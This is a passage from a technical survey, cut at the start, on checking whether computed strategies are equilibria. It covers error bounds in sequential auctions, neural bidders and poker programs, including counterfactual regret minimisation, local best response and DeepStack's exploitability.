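$$3H^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(4H/\delta)}{2T}}$$

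for *T* training episodes with rewards between 0 and 1. With *H* = 100, δ = 0.05 and a million episodes, this term alone is about 64, when no policy can earn more than 100. As a certificate for an individual agent the bound is therefore too loose to be of much use.

It is more useful as a source of hypotheses. The theory suggests that an agent should be more rational in deployment if it is trained with regularisation, which restricts how complicated the learned value function can become, or in randomly varied environments. It should be less rational if deployment differs more from training. Qian and colleagues report that experiments with a deep Q-network, a standard algorithm that learns action values with a neural network, agreed with all of these predictions. They used two environments, the taxi task and a small grid world with a cliff. Both are small enough for a computer to calculate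 $Q^*$ exactly, so one could just as well check every one-shot deviation.

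## Bounding losses in sequential auctions round by round

A few problems, including sequential auctions, have enough structure that a tester doesn't need to sample states. Sequential auctions sell several items one after another. In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification*, Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken (2023) compute bidding strategies for these auctions and then bound how much any bidder could gain by deviating, for every private value and every history of play.

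### A two-round auction

The running example has three bidders and two identical items, sold one per round. Each bidder wants only one item and has a private value for it, which economists call the bidder's type, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In each round the bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins the item, pays their bid and leaves. The auctioneer announces the winning bid before the second round.

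This auction has a known equilibrium, in which a bidder with value θ bids θ/3 in the first round and θ/2 in the second. First-round bids are low because a loser can bid again in the second round. If the highest value is *x*, the first item sells for *x*/3. The other two values are then uniform between 0 and *x*, and the larger of them is 2*x*/3 on average. The second item sells for half the larger value, so its expected price is also *x*/3.

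A policy here gives a bid for every value and every announced price. Its one-shot deviations are impossible to list because there is a continuum of values and a continuum of bids for each. Every announced price also starts a different second round, so there are infinitely many second rounds to check, including those after prices above 1/3, which never occur in equilibrium.

Beliefs complicate the problem further, because the right second-round bids depend on the first-round strategies. Suppose the first item sells for 0.2. The remaining bidders conclude that the others' values are at most 0.6 if everyone bid a third of their value, but at most 0.2 if everyone bid their full value. We therefore cannot simply solve the last round first and work backwards.

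Thoma and colleagues look for an ε-perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which no bidder of any type, at any history, can gain more than ε by changing strategy for the rest of the auction, given the bidder's beliefs about the others. These beliefs must start from the true distribution of values and follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. When ε = 0, every bidder is sequentially rational.

### Putting the beliefs into the state

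We can fix this by making the beliefs part of the state. A public belief state consists of the round, the items won so far and what everyone believes about each bidder's type. It leaves out the announced prices because they affect later rounds only by changing these beliefs. We can then solve the last round first, once for every possible belief. When we solve the first round, we look up the solution for the belief each price leads to.

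Each round then becomes a one-round "stage auction", whose payoff is the profit in this round plus the expected profit from the next belief state on. If the bids are in equilibrium in the stage auction at every belief state, and the beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies, the strategies form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of the whole auction. This is the one-shot deviation principle again, since a bidder in a stage auction can change only the current bid.

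The strategies must treat two histories alike if both lead to the same belief state. Thoma and colleagues prove that if the other bidders respond only to the belief state, a bidder's expected profit from any plan also depends only on the belief state. The bidder therefore cannot gain by reacting to the exact price instead.

There are still infinitely many belief states, so they divide the range of values into cells, usually 100, and require all types in a cell to submit the same bid. A price can then only rule whole cells in or out. With 100 cells, that could still leave up to 2<sup>100</sup> beliefs about each bidder, but they also require bids to increase with value. The winning bid then reveals only an upper limit on the other bidders' values, and the number of beliefs grows linearly with the number of cells.

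Suppose there are two cells, types up to 0.5 bid 0, and higher types bid 0.5. Bidder 1 wins all ties. If bidder 1 wins with a bid of 0, both rivals must have low values, and if bidder 1 wins with 0.5, they could have any values. No type bids 0.25, so a win by bidder 1 at that bid has probability zero. Bayes' rule does not determine beliefs after such an event, and the definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium leaves them open. Thoma and colleagues therefore map every such event to one of their existing belief states. Here a rival with a high value would have bid 0.5 and won, so they treat the event as if bidder 1 had won with 0.

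The check covers the off-path histories that sampling would miss, because every history leads to one of finitely many belief states and the check visits all of them. The certificate holds only for the chosen beliefs, though, and other equilibrium concepts place stricter conditions on beliefs after unexpected actions. In this example the choice of beliefs is harmless, because a bidder who wins with an unexpected bid leaves the auction, and nobody sees an unexpected bid that loses.

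To find the strategies, the algorithm starts from truthful bidding in each stage auction. It then repeatedly looks for each bidder's best response and moves the current bids part of the way towards it. This process is not guaranteed to converge. Even if it does, the result is only an equilibrium among strategies that are constant on cells, and real bidders are not restricted to those strategies.

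Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018), in *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, give an extreme example of how restricting bids can hide profitable deviations. If bidders may bid only 0, an algorithm immediately finds a perfect equilibrium, because nobody has a profitable deviation among the permitted bids. They therefore separate the search for strategies, which may take any shortcut, from a verification step that allows every possible bid. Their method is for single-round auctions, and Thoma and colleagues extend it to several rounds.

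### Adding up the rounds

Write $L_t(\theta,\beta)$ for the most that a bidder of type θ could gain in round $t$ at belief state β by changing any number of the remaining bids. Write $g_t(\theta,\beta)$ for the immediate loss, the most that the bidder could gain by changing only the current bid. This is the one-step gain under another name. The decomposition theorem is

$$L_t(\theta,\beta) \;\le\; g_t(\theta,\beta) + \max_{\beta'} L_{t+1}(\theta,\beta'),$$

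where β′ ranges over the belief states that can follow β.

To prove the bound, we switch the bidder to its best alternative plan in two steps. We first change only the current bid, which gains at most $g_t$. We then change the later bids. Because this second change leaves the current bid alone, it does not affect the possible next belief states or their probabilities. The extra gain is therefore an average of the gains at those states, so it is at most the largest of them.

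No further loss is possible after the last round, so applying the theorem repeatedly bounds the total loss by the sum of each round's immediate loss. This bound refines the *H*ε bound for tasks of *H* steps because it uses each round's own loss instead of the largest loss for every round.

In an invented two-round example, the largest immediate loss is 0.003 in the first round, and in the second it is 0.001 after a low price and 0.004 after a high price. Summing the largest loss in each round shows that no bidder can gain more than 0.003 + 0.004 = 0.007, whereas the *H*ε bound gives 2 × 0.004 = 0.008. The true loss may be much smaller. If the low price follows nine times out of ten, the bidder can gain at most 0.003 + 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.0043, but the theorem's bound does not depend on these probabilities.

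The final bound is even looser, because it takes the worst type separately in each round. In the invented example, the 0.003 might be the loss of a bidder with a value of 0.9, and the 0.004 the loss of a bidder with a value of 0.3. The bound adds the two losses even though no bidder has both values. The advantage is that each round needs only one number per belief state.

### Covering every possible value

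We still need the largest immediate loss over a continuum of types. Bosshard and colleagues found a way to bound it with finitely many calculations.

For a fixed bid, a bidder's expected profit is the probability of winning times the value, minus the expected payment. If the bidders' values are independent, neither the probability nor the payment depends on the bidder's own value, so the profit plotted against the value is a straight line. The best achievable profit at each value is the highest of these lines, so it forms a convex curve, which lies on or below the straight line joining any two of its points between those points.

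Within a cell, the strategy's bid is fixed, so its profit is linear in the bidder's value. The best achievable profit never rises above the straight line joining the best achievable profits at the cell's two ends. The loss is therefore at most the gap between two straight lines, which is largest at one end, so checking both ends bounds the loss for every value in the cell.

Suppose a bidder in a single-round first-price auction faces one opponent, who has a uniform value and bids half of it. A bid of *b* up to 0.5 wins with probability 2*b*, and the best bid for a value θ is θ/2, which earns θ²/2. Suppose the strategy bids 0.2 for every value in the cell from 0.4 to 0.5. At 0.4 this is the best bid, so the loss is 0. At 0.5 it earns 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, while the best bid earns 0.125. The loss is therefore at most 0.005 everywhere in the cell. If we make the cell ten times narrower, the bound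 falls to 0.00005.

A bidder who wants several bundles of items has one value for each, so with *d* bundles the cells become boxes with 2<sup>*d*</sup> corners. Checking the corners is enough, by the same argument. With several rounds, the bidder's own later bids also change from cell to cell, so the best achievable profit is convex only within each cell. The argument still holds because it requires convexity only within cells.

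Bosshard and colleagues compared this upper bound with a lower bound, the largest loss found at the grid points. They averaged both over eight auction settings. With 512 grid points the gap was extremely small, and with 8,192 the bounds agreed to within the computer's rounding error. If the values are correlated, the straight-line argument fails and only the lower bound still holds.

### What the calculations found

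Thoma and colleagues first tested their algorithm on auctions with known equilibria. The auctions had up to five bidders and four items, and some had reserve prices, below which the seller would not sell. In others, a buyer procured a contract, either whole or in two halves. The computed bids differed from the known ones by an L<sub>2</sub> distance (a kind of average difference) of 0.003 to 0.014. Each setting took 3 to 176 core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for one hour).

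These distances show that the search works, but they are not certificates. One can compute them only if the equilibrium is already known, and strategies that are close on average may still be costly for a few types. To save time in most of these settings, Thoma and colleagues solved the second round as if bidder 1 had won the first, regardless of who had won. They note that such a simplification could make a verification bound incorrect.

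They report a computed ε for only one auction, which had no known equilibrium. It sells two items, A and B, one after the other in second-price rounds, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. One local bidder wants only A and another wants only B, and each has a value between 0 and 1. A global bidder wants both and values the pair at between 0 and 2. With 200 cells, the computed ε was 1.47 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, less than 0.01% of the largest possible value.

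In the second round everyone bids truthfully, which is always a best response in a final second-price round. In the first round, the global bidder bids less than her full value if that value is below about 1.1, because she may buy A and then fail to get B. Above that she bids her full value, so her bids jump there.

### The proved bound and the computed number

The theorem bounds the true loss by a sum of exact immediate losses, which nobody has computed. To find the best bid at a corner, the program uses pattern search, which starts from the current bid, tries bids on either side, moves if one is better, and otherwise halves the step. It can miss a better bid that is further away, which makes the computed loss too low. Bosshard and colleagues acknowledge that no known algorithm is certain to find the best bid in finite time.

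The program also estimates each expected profit by Monte Carlo sampling, averaging the profit over many random draws of the opponents' values. Thoma and colleagues used up to 200,000 samples for verification. If individual profits have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of that many independent samples has a standard error of about 0.0007, several times the reported ε. Bosshard and colleagues greatly reduced this noise by spreading the samples evenly and comparing bids on the same samples, but neither paper gives a confidence interval for ε.

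The global bidder's reported strategy gives a reason to doubt the search. Suppose she values the pair at 1.2. If she wins A, she will bid 1.2 for B, always win, and pay 0.5 on average, so A is worth 0.7 to her. Yet the strategy bids 1.2 for A, so against a truthful local bidder she will sometimes pay between 0.7 and 1 for it. Bidding 0.7 instead would earn her 0.045 more on average, about 300 times the computed ε.

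The small ε may still be right, perhaps because the local bidder in the computed strategies rarely bids above 0.7. That wouldn't reduce his payoff, because the jump in the global bidder's strategy leaves a gap in which his exact bid doesn't matter. But the search may also have missed the better bid. It starts from a truthful bid of 1.2, and against a truthful local bidder every bid above 1 wins at the same price, so small changes don't change the payoff and the search can stop where it began. The verification uses the same search, so it could miss the same gain. Trying bids across the whole range from 0 to 2 would show whether the search missed a better bid.

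A smaller doubt is that the printed pseudocode searches for the best bid only at each cell's lower corner and reuses it at the other corners, whereas the theorem requires the best bid at each corner. In the earlier example, reusing the bid of 0.2 at a value of 0.5 would give a loss of 0 instead of 0.005. This may just be a misprint, and the published code would show whether it is.

The evidence for the single-round numbers is better. Bosshard and colleagues ran their program 50 times in each of 16 settings with known equilibria. The computed ε was below 0.00001 every time, and the bids were always within 0.0039 of the known ones. When they repeated only the verification with new random samples, ε varied by less than a millionth. This shows that sampling noise was small, but repetition could not reveal a better bid that the search missed every time. The comparison with the known equilibria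 is more convincing because it does not rely on the search.

### Neural bidders

Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023), in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, train neural networks to bid. The networks play against each other for 10,000 iterations and learn by REINFORCE or by PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. Each network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and the program draws the bid from that distribution. The networks take numbers as input and need not treat similar values alike, so there are no cells or short lists of belief states.

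Their verifier tests one bidder at a time and keeps the other networks fixed. It divides the bidder's possible observations and bids into 64 steps. It then simulates about two million starting situations, and in each one it tries every bid on the grid, samples the opponents' bids and repeats this in the next round. It works backwards from the last round to find the best bid for each cell of observations, which gives the best strategy on the grid. The estimated loss is the average profit of that strategy minus that of the bidder's network.

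This search compares whole strategies, so there are no worst cases to add up over the rounds. It also works for correlated values and for risk-averse bidders, when profit is not linear in the value. However, each extra round multiplies the number of simulated games by the number of bids on the grid. A two-round game took about two minutes on one graphics processor, and a similar four-round game took about five hours.

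A grid can miss a profitable deviation. In an example from Pieroth and colleagues, a follower rewards a leader only for choosing exactly √2, which is never on a grid of binary fractions. To exclude such cases, they assume that the opponents' strategies and the information passed between rounds are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. They also require profits to change continuously with the bids, and they consider only deterministic, Lipschitz continuous deviations.

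Under these assumptions, they prove that the estimated loss is at least the true loss in the limit of infinitely many simulations and then an infinitely fine grid. The theorem does not bound the error at 64 steps. Auctions of indivisible items don't meet the assumptions, because the smallest increase can turn a losing bid into a winning one, so the evidence for these auctions is only empirical.

The table gives the estimated losses for sequential auctions with one more bidder than items, averaged over ten training runs.

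| Payment rule | Rounds | REINFORCE | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| First-price | 2 | 0.0013 | 0.0003 |
| First-price | 4 | −0.0005 | −0.0016 |
| Second-price | 1 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Second-price | 2 | 0.0033 | 0.0020 |
| Second-price | 4 | 0.0050 | 0.0039 |

These losses are small compared with what bidders earn. In the two-round second-price auction, for example, a bidder earns 0.25 on average in the known equilibrium. When Pieroth and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the three bidders in that auction, the networks repeatedly settled on an asymmetric equilibrium that the researchers could not find in the literature. Two bidders bid more than in the symmetric equilibrium and one bid less. Their estimated losses were below 0.001.

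A true loss cannot be negative, because a bidder can always keep the current strategy. Where the table shows a negative loss, the network did better than every strategy on the grid, so the estimate is not an upper bound. The error was larger in a pricing game where a follower sees the leader's price before choosing its own. The follower often does best by matching the price exactly, which a strategy with 64 steps cannot do. Against the leader's known equilibrium strategy, the trained followers earned 0.034 and 0.044 less than the best response. Against the trained leaders, the verifier estimated their losses at −0.013 and −0.003. The two comparisons use slightly different opponents, and the errors are modest relative to the follower's equilibrium payoff of about 2.27, but they are dangerous because they understate the loss.

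### Judging a strategy before the auction starts

Pieroth and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium and measure the loss *ex ante*, meaning on average before the bidders learn their values. As with averages over states, the average can be small even when a rare type has a large loss. Thoma and colleagues require the loss to be small for every type.

The difference is greater off the equilibrium path. In the first-price auction with three bidders and two items, the first price never exceeds 1/3 in equilibrium. A network's second-round bid after a price of 0.6 therefore has no effect on its *ex ante* loss, however bad the bid is. The verifier uses the network's replies to unusual prices when it tests deviations by *other* bidders, but it takes those replies as given. A deviation may therefore look unprofitable only because of an empty threat, like the ruinous price war. A perfect Bayesian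 equilibrium excludes such threats because it requires a good continuation after every price.

Pieroth and colleagues chose the weaker concept because game theorists still disagree about how to define perfect Bayesian equilibrium when values and bids are continuous. Thoma and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by working with finitely many belief states.

### The cost of verification in general

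In a finite game where nobody has private information, one can check a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the game. For games with private information, Pieroth and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Yang Cai and Christos Papadimitriou as showing that verifying a Bayesian equilibrium is NP-hard, even if one allows a constant error. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem efficiently.

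The corner-point method doesn't contradict this, because the computation it requires grows quickly outside small auctions. With 100 cells per dimension, the program must check 100 cells for a bidder who values a single item, but a million for one who values three different bundles. Each of those million cells has eight corners, and the program must find a best bid at every corner. More rounds and less orderly strategies also multiply the number of belief states. However, hardness results are about the worst case, and many auctions that economists study have few rounds and simple values.

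Thoma and colleagues propose combining their decomposition with deep reinforcement learning to handle larger auctions. Part of this is straightforward because the verification doesn't depend on how the strategy was found. One could train a network, record its bids at the grid points and use each recorded bid for a whole cell. The certificate would apply to this simplified strategy, not to the network itself. In auctions with several rounds, one would also have to record a bid at every belief state, including those that never occurred in training, and poor bids there would increase the bound. The method still wouldn't cover correlated values, because the corner-point argument requires independence.

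## Checking poker programs when cards are hidden

A poker player acts without seeing the opponent's cards. Situations that differ only in those cards look the same to her and form one information set, so her policy must treat them alike. To compare two actions there, she needs a belief, which assigns a probability to each situation in the set. The value of an action is its average value across those situations, weighted by the belief, so a measured one-step gain can be wrong if the belief is wrong.

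In poker, the belief about the opponent's hand comes from the opponent's earlier moves. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, always bets with a strong one and bets a quarter of the time with a weak one. After a bet, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80% that the hand is strong. Poker researchers call this distribution over hands the opponent's range. Calculating it requires the opponent's policy, and the result is undefined after a move that the policy never makes.

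### A wrong belief that hides a better plan

This problem can arise even with a single player, at an information set that her plan avoids. Suppose nature picks A or B with equal chance, and the player doesn't see which. If she chooses Out, she gets a payoff of 1 and the game ends. If she chooses In, she then chooses between *l*, which gives her 4 in A and 0 in B, and *r*, which gives her 0 in A and 1 in B. Her plan is to choose Out, and to choose *r* if she ever reaches the second choice. She believes that the state would surely be B if she reached it.

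This plan passes both single-step checks. At the start, changing Out to In while keeping *r* lowers her payoff from 1 to 0.5. After In, she believes that *l* would give her 0 and *r* would give her 1, so she has no reason to change. Yet choosing In and then *l* would give her 2, twice her plan's payoff.

The proof of the one-shot deviation principle fails here in the same way it did for preferences that reverse. It starts from the better plan, In and *l*, and undoes the last change by switching *l* back to *r*. This looks like a gain of 1 under the belief after In, but it is a loss of 1.5 under the probabilities at the start.

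With the correct belief of one half, *l* is worth 2 after In and *r* is worth 0.5, so the one-step gain is 1.5 and the plan fails the second check, as it should. Bayes' rule allows the wrong belief only because the plan never chooses In. But the player hasn't seen the state, so choosing In gives her no information about it.

### Which beliefs make the check valid

Hendon and colleagues proved that the principle holds under a condition called pre-consistency. Roughly, a player must update her belief by Bayes' rule from one of her information sets to the next whenever some choice of her own could have led there, even if her plan doesn't include that choice. In the example, the belief after In must therefore be one half.

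In *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* (2002), Perea weakened pre-consistency to a condition he called updating consistency and proved it both necessary and sufficient for the one-deviation property. Its necessity depends on his definition, under which a policy and its beliefs have the property if, *for all possible payoffs*, passing every single-step check rules out a gain from any combination of changes. A wrong belief may therefore be harmless in a particular game. If *r* paid more than *l* in both states, for example, the player's belief after In wouldn't matter. But if the beliefs violate updating consistency, then for some payoffs the single-step checks miss a better plan.

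Beliefs that make the check valid can still be strange. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, gives an example in which the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sender, who doesn't see the state, chooses a test of it, and a receiver sees the chosen test and its result. The receiver can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one worth 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. The sender wants the receiver to take the risky action in both states.

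The sender's best test always reports 1 in state 1 and reports 1 half the time in state 0. After a report of 1, the probability of state 1 is 2/3, just high enough for the receiver to take the risk, so she does so three times out of four. But if the receiver expects a perfectly accurate test, and would be certain the state is 0 if the sender chose any other, then the sender chooses the accurate test and the receiver takes the risk only half the time.

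The receiver moves only once, so a single-step check of her strategy is a complete check, and she passes it. But her belief treats the sender's surprising choice as evidence about something the sender never saw. Watson's plain consistency condition rules this out by requiring a player to update separately about matters that were independent before. As with the auction certificates, passing the single-step checks establishes sequential rationality only relative to the stated beliefs.

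### Regret at one information set

Poker programs mostly avoid the problem of a player's own unplayed moves by leaving her probabilities out of the weights. The standard method is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues, 2020) restates CFR's main theorem.

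Let *I* be an information set of player *i*, and let π contain a policy for every player. The counterfactual value of action *a* at *I* is

$$v_I(a;\pi) = \sum_{h\in I} P(h;\pi_{-i})\, u_i(ha;\pi),$$

where $P(h;\pi_{-i})$ is the probability that chance and the other players make the moves leading to history *h*, and $u_i(ha;\pi)$ is player *i*'s expected payoff if she takes *a* there and everyone then follows π. The weights assume that player *i* does whatever it takes to reach *I*. In the example, nature is the only other mover, so after In the counterfactual values are 0.5 × 4 = 2 for *l* and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for *r*, even though the plan never goes there.

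CFR plays the game against itself for many rounds and changes the policies after each one. The regret at *I* after *T* rounds is how much more the best single action there would have earned, in counterfactual value:

$$R_I = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[v_I(a;\pi^t) - v_I(\pi^t)\big],$$

where $v_I(\pi^t)$ is the counterfactual value of what the player actually did at *I* in round *t*. Her overall regret *R* is how much more she would have earned over all the rounds with the best fixed policy. The theorem is

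$$\frac{R}{T} \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_I \max(R_I, 0),$$

with the sum over all her information sets. For a single round of the plan "Out, *r*", the regret is 0 at the start and 1.5 after In. The sum is 1.5, and the best policy indeed earns only 1 more than the plan.

As in the decomposition for auctions, the proof first changes the current action and then the later ones. The first change gains at most the regret at the current information set, and the second gains at most the total regret from the information sets that can come next. These gains can be added without further weighting because counterfactual values already include the probability that the other players lead the game to each information set. Repeating the argument down to the last decisions leaves a sum of local regrets. The argument relies on perfect recall, which ensures that only one sequence of the player's own information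 sets and actions leads to each information set.

CFR can therefore give every information set its own learning rule. The usual rule, regret matching, sets each action's probability in proportion to its accumulated regret, treating negative regret as zero. If three actions have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, their probabilities in the next round are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. Under this rule, total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret approaches zero.

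In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's winnings are the other's losses, if each player's average regret is at most ε, their average policies form an approximate equilibrium in which neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating. The recorded regrets are then a certificate, provided the program visits every information set and computes the values exactly. For poker, that is a very large computation. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, report that Cepheus, a program that essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em, took over 900 processor years and 11 terabytes of storage. Limit hold'em has fixed bet sizes and about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, while the no-limit version has more than 10<sup>160</sup>.

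### What regret leaves out

Outside two-player zero-sum games, low regret does not generally make the average policies an equilibrium. Morrill and colleagues therefore suggest judging a learner by *hindsight rationality*. A learner is rational in hindsight if no deviation in a given set would have improved its average result over the rounds played. They treat the policies from those rounds as recommendations, and a deviation specifies when the player follows them. The table compares four types of deviation. All but the external deviation target a chosen information set.

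| Type of deviation | Before the target | At the target | After the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | Fixed policy throughout | – | – |
| Action | Follow recommendations | Change the action | Follow recommendations |
| Causal | Follow recommendations | Change the action | Fixed policy |
| Counterfactual | Play to reach the target | Change the action | Follow recommendations |

An action deviation is a one-shot deviation judged from the start of the game. Checking only these deviations can therefore miss the kind of flaw that let the delivery robot's bad policy pass at the depot. In the earlier *n*-choice task with *n* = 2, changing either of the two wrong choices alone gains nothing. Morrill and colleagues show that a basic form of policy-gradient learning, with a separate set of probabilities for each information set, eliminates regret for action deviations. Even with that guarantee,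 the learner could still get stuck in this task. A counterfactual deviation can change both choices and find the improvement.

Counterfactual deviations have a different weakness. In one of Morrill and colleagues' games, two players play rock-paper-scissors, and player 1 then privately predicts whether the opponent chose rock. She gets a bonus *b* if she correctly predicts rock and *b*/3 if she correctly predicts something else. Both players lose a point if they draw, and learners in this kind of game can settle into a cycle in which they never draw but use all three moves equally often. In that cycle, always predicting rock earns *b*/3 on average, and never predicting it earns 2*b*/9. Player 1 would earn another *b*/9 by predicting rock except when she has chosen it herself, since the opponent never chooses rock in those rounds. CFR does not detect this gain because it values each prediction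 as if she had chosen rock in every round, which would remove the correlation between the players' moves. In the experiments, the possible gain from such deviations did not keep shrinking as CFR ran.

Judging deviations only from the start can also miss flaws that take several corrections to fix. In an example by Revan MacQueen, player 1 can stop and get 1, or continue. If she continues, player 2 publicly moves left or right with equal probability, and player 1 then gets −2 for a bad action or 2 for a good one. The recommendation is to stop, and to choose the bad action if play continues. A counterfactual deviation can correct the choice after left or after right, but not both, so continuing would earn 0 on average, less than the 1 from stopping. An external deviation can correct both choices and earn 2.

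The remedy is *observable sequential rationality*, which requires that no deviation in the set have a positive average gain, measured in counterfactual value, from any information set. In MacQueen's game, the bad actions after left and after right now both fail immediately. This requirement is weaker than full sequential rationality only at information sets that the other players never lead to, where all counterfactual values are zero and any behaviour passes.

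Morrill and colleagues also bound how much a deviation can gain. Suppose that, from every information set, no counterfactual deviation gains more than *f* on average for each action it changes. Then, from any information set, no counterfactual or external deviation gains more than *f* times the number of the player's information sets. Small gains add up, as in the earlier bounds on total loss. With 1,000 information sets and *f* = 0.001, the bound is 1.

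*Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2021) extends this to other types of deviation. For any set of deviations, it is enough to check, from every information set, the versions that change behaviour along a single path. With 100 information sets and two actions at each, there are 2<sup>100</sup> external deviations but only about 200 counterfactual ones. The paper also generalises CFR to an algorithm that can compete with richer sets of deviations. In benchmark games, richer sets usually led to better play.

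Both papers originally claimed that counterfactual deviations cover external ones without any further condition, but MacQueen's example shows that one is needed. The corrected texts require observable sequential rationality, and Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) marked each affected passage in a corrected edition of the second paper. The mistake shows how easily the words "at every state" can be left out of a theorem of this kind, but it did not affect CFR's original guarantee, because CFR controls regret at every information set.

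### Playing against the program

An observably sequentially rational program may still respond absurdly to a bet that its opponents never made in training. Exploitability measures how much the best possible opponent would win, so it reflects any such weakness that an opponent could profit from. But nobody can compute that opponent's policy exactly in no-limit hold'em.

Playing programs against each other is a poor way to measure how easily each one can be beaten. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy can't be beaten on average, yet it only ties with a program that always plays rock, which is trivial to beat. Lisý and Bowling therefore built an opponent called local best response (LBR), which looks for a program's mistakes while playing against it. LBR needs the program's action probabilities for every hand the program could hold.

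LBR starts with equal probabilities for all the hands the program could have and updates them by Bayes' rule after each of the program's moves. There are 1,326 two-card hands, few enough to do this exactly. To choose its own action, LBR assumes that the program may fold straight afterwards, but that otherwise both players will check or call until the end. Suppose the pot is 10, there is no bet to match, and LBR has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is then worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. If LBR bets 10, the program folds 60% of the time, and against the hands that stay in LBR wins only 20% of the time. The bet is worth

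$$0.6\times 10 + 0.4\times(0.2\times 20 - 0.8\times 10) = 4.4,$$

so LBR bets.

LBR's assumption about future play is usually false, but this affects only how well it chooses its actions. LBR still plays real hands by the rules, so its expected winnings can't be more than those of the best possible opponent, which makes its winnings a lower bound on exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. These programs had solved a simplified game that groups similar hands and allows only a few bet sizes. They also tested "Full Cards", a program that distinguishes all hands but considers only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues later ran the same test on their own program, DeepStack (*DeepStack*, 2017). The table shows LBR's winnings in thousandths of a big blind (the larger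 forced bet) per hand. In the last two columns, LBR only checked or called in the first two of the four betting rounds.

| Program | LBR may only fold or call | Pot-sized and all-in bets allowed late | 56 actions allowed late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |
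| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 |

Professionals consider 50 a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. The three competition programs would therefore lose less to their worst opponent by folding every hand than by playing. In the 2016 competition, the top three programs' average results against one another differed by less than 20. Most of the losses to a worst opponent came from bets that the programs' simplified games already included, so the main cause was grouping the cards.

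### When local best response finds nothing

A large win for LBR shows, up to sampling error, that the program has a flaw, but a small win or a loss puts no upper limit on exploitability, because a better opponent might have won much more. Against Full Cards, LBR lost 536 per hand when it could use only the program's own bet sizes, while an exact best response with the same bet sizes won 90. LBR won 2,403 when it could use other bets. A tester who had seen only the first two of these settings in the table might have concluded that the program was very hard to beat.

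LBR can also do worse with more options. Against Hyperborean, it won 4,675 when it waited for the last two rounds before using its 56 actions, but only 574 when it could use them from the beginning, because it bet too early and the program folded before making a bigger mistake. LBR falls short of the best opponent even against a program that always calls. The best opponent waits for all the cards before deciding whether to go all-in, and wins about 50 big blinds per hand. LBR went all-in as soon as its chance of winning exceeded one half, and won only 34.

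DeepStack's result is still better evidence than a single failed search, because it beat LBR in all four settings that Moravčík and colleagues tried, including the one that revealed Full Cards' weakness. They note that this suggests finding any flaws in DeepStack would take a more sophisticated search, though it does not prove there are none. One option is to train an opponent by reinforcement learning, as researchers have done for Go.

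Each time DeepStack has to act, it solves the part of the game ahead of it again, a method called continual re-solving, so it does not store a complete policy. It stores its own range and an upper bound on what the opponent could expect with each possible hand. The new solution must keep the opponent's expected values within those bounds, so that the opponent can't profit from steering the game into this position. Near the start of a hand, DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the betting round and uses a neural network to estimate the counterfactual values beyond it.

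Moravčík and colleagues prove that if the network's error is always below ε and each re-solve uses *T* rounds of CFR, the exploitability is less than

$$k_1\varepsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the game. This would be a certificate, but it does not apply to the program that played. To act in a few seconds, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the theorem. The reported network errors are also averages over randomly generated positions, whereas the theorem needs a bound on the error at every position the solver may ask about.

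DeepStack also played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 0.492 big blinds per hand. This is good evidence of how DeepStack would do against strong humans, but it doesn't bound the program's exploitability, because the professionals were not computing best responses to its policy.

### Exact exploitability for neural policies

In games of moderate size, researchers can compute the best response exactly, so their tests of neural policies don't depend on how good the test opponent is. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released exact exploitability calculations for five large games and used them to compare learning algorithms over more than 7,000 training runs. Algorithms based on CFR, on best responses to opponents' past play, or on growing pools of such responses did not outperform ordinary policy-gradient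 methods such as PPO. Many researchers had developed these alternatives in the belief that ordinary methods fail in self-play with hidden information.

The comparison may not carry over to games in which rewards are hard to find. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) notes that the earlier test games required little exploration, and introduces longer ones whose exploitability is still quick to compute. It also tests starting some training games from positions taken from existing data. Policy-gradient methods then reached low exploitability in much harder games, but the starting positions could bias the equilibrium they learned. This is probably another problem of beliefs, because starting two players in the middle of a game means choosing how likely each hidden hand is, and those probabilities should depend on how the players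 would have got there. When a game has no hidden information, a tester can reset it to any state without choosing such probabilities.

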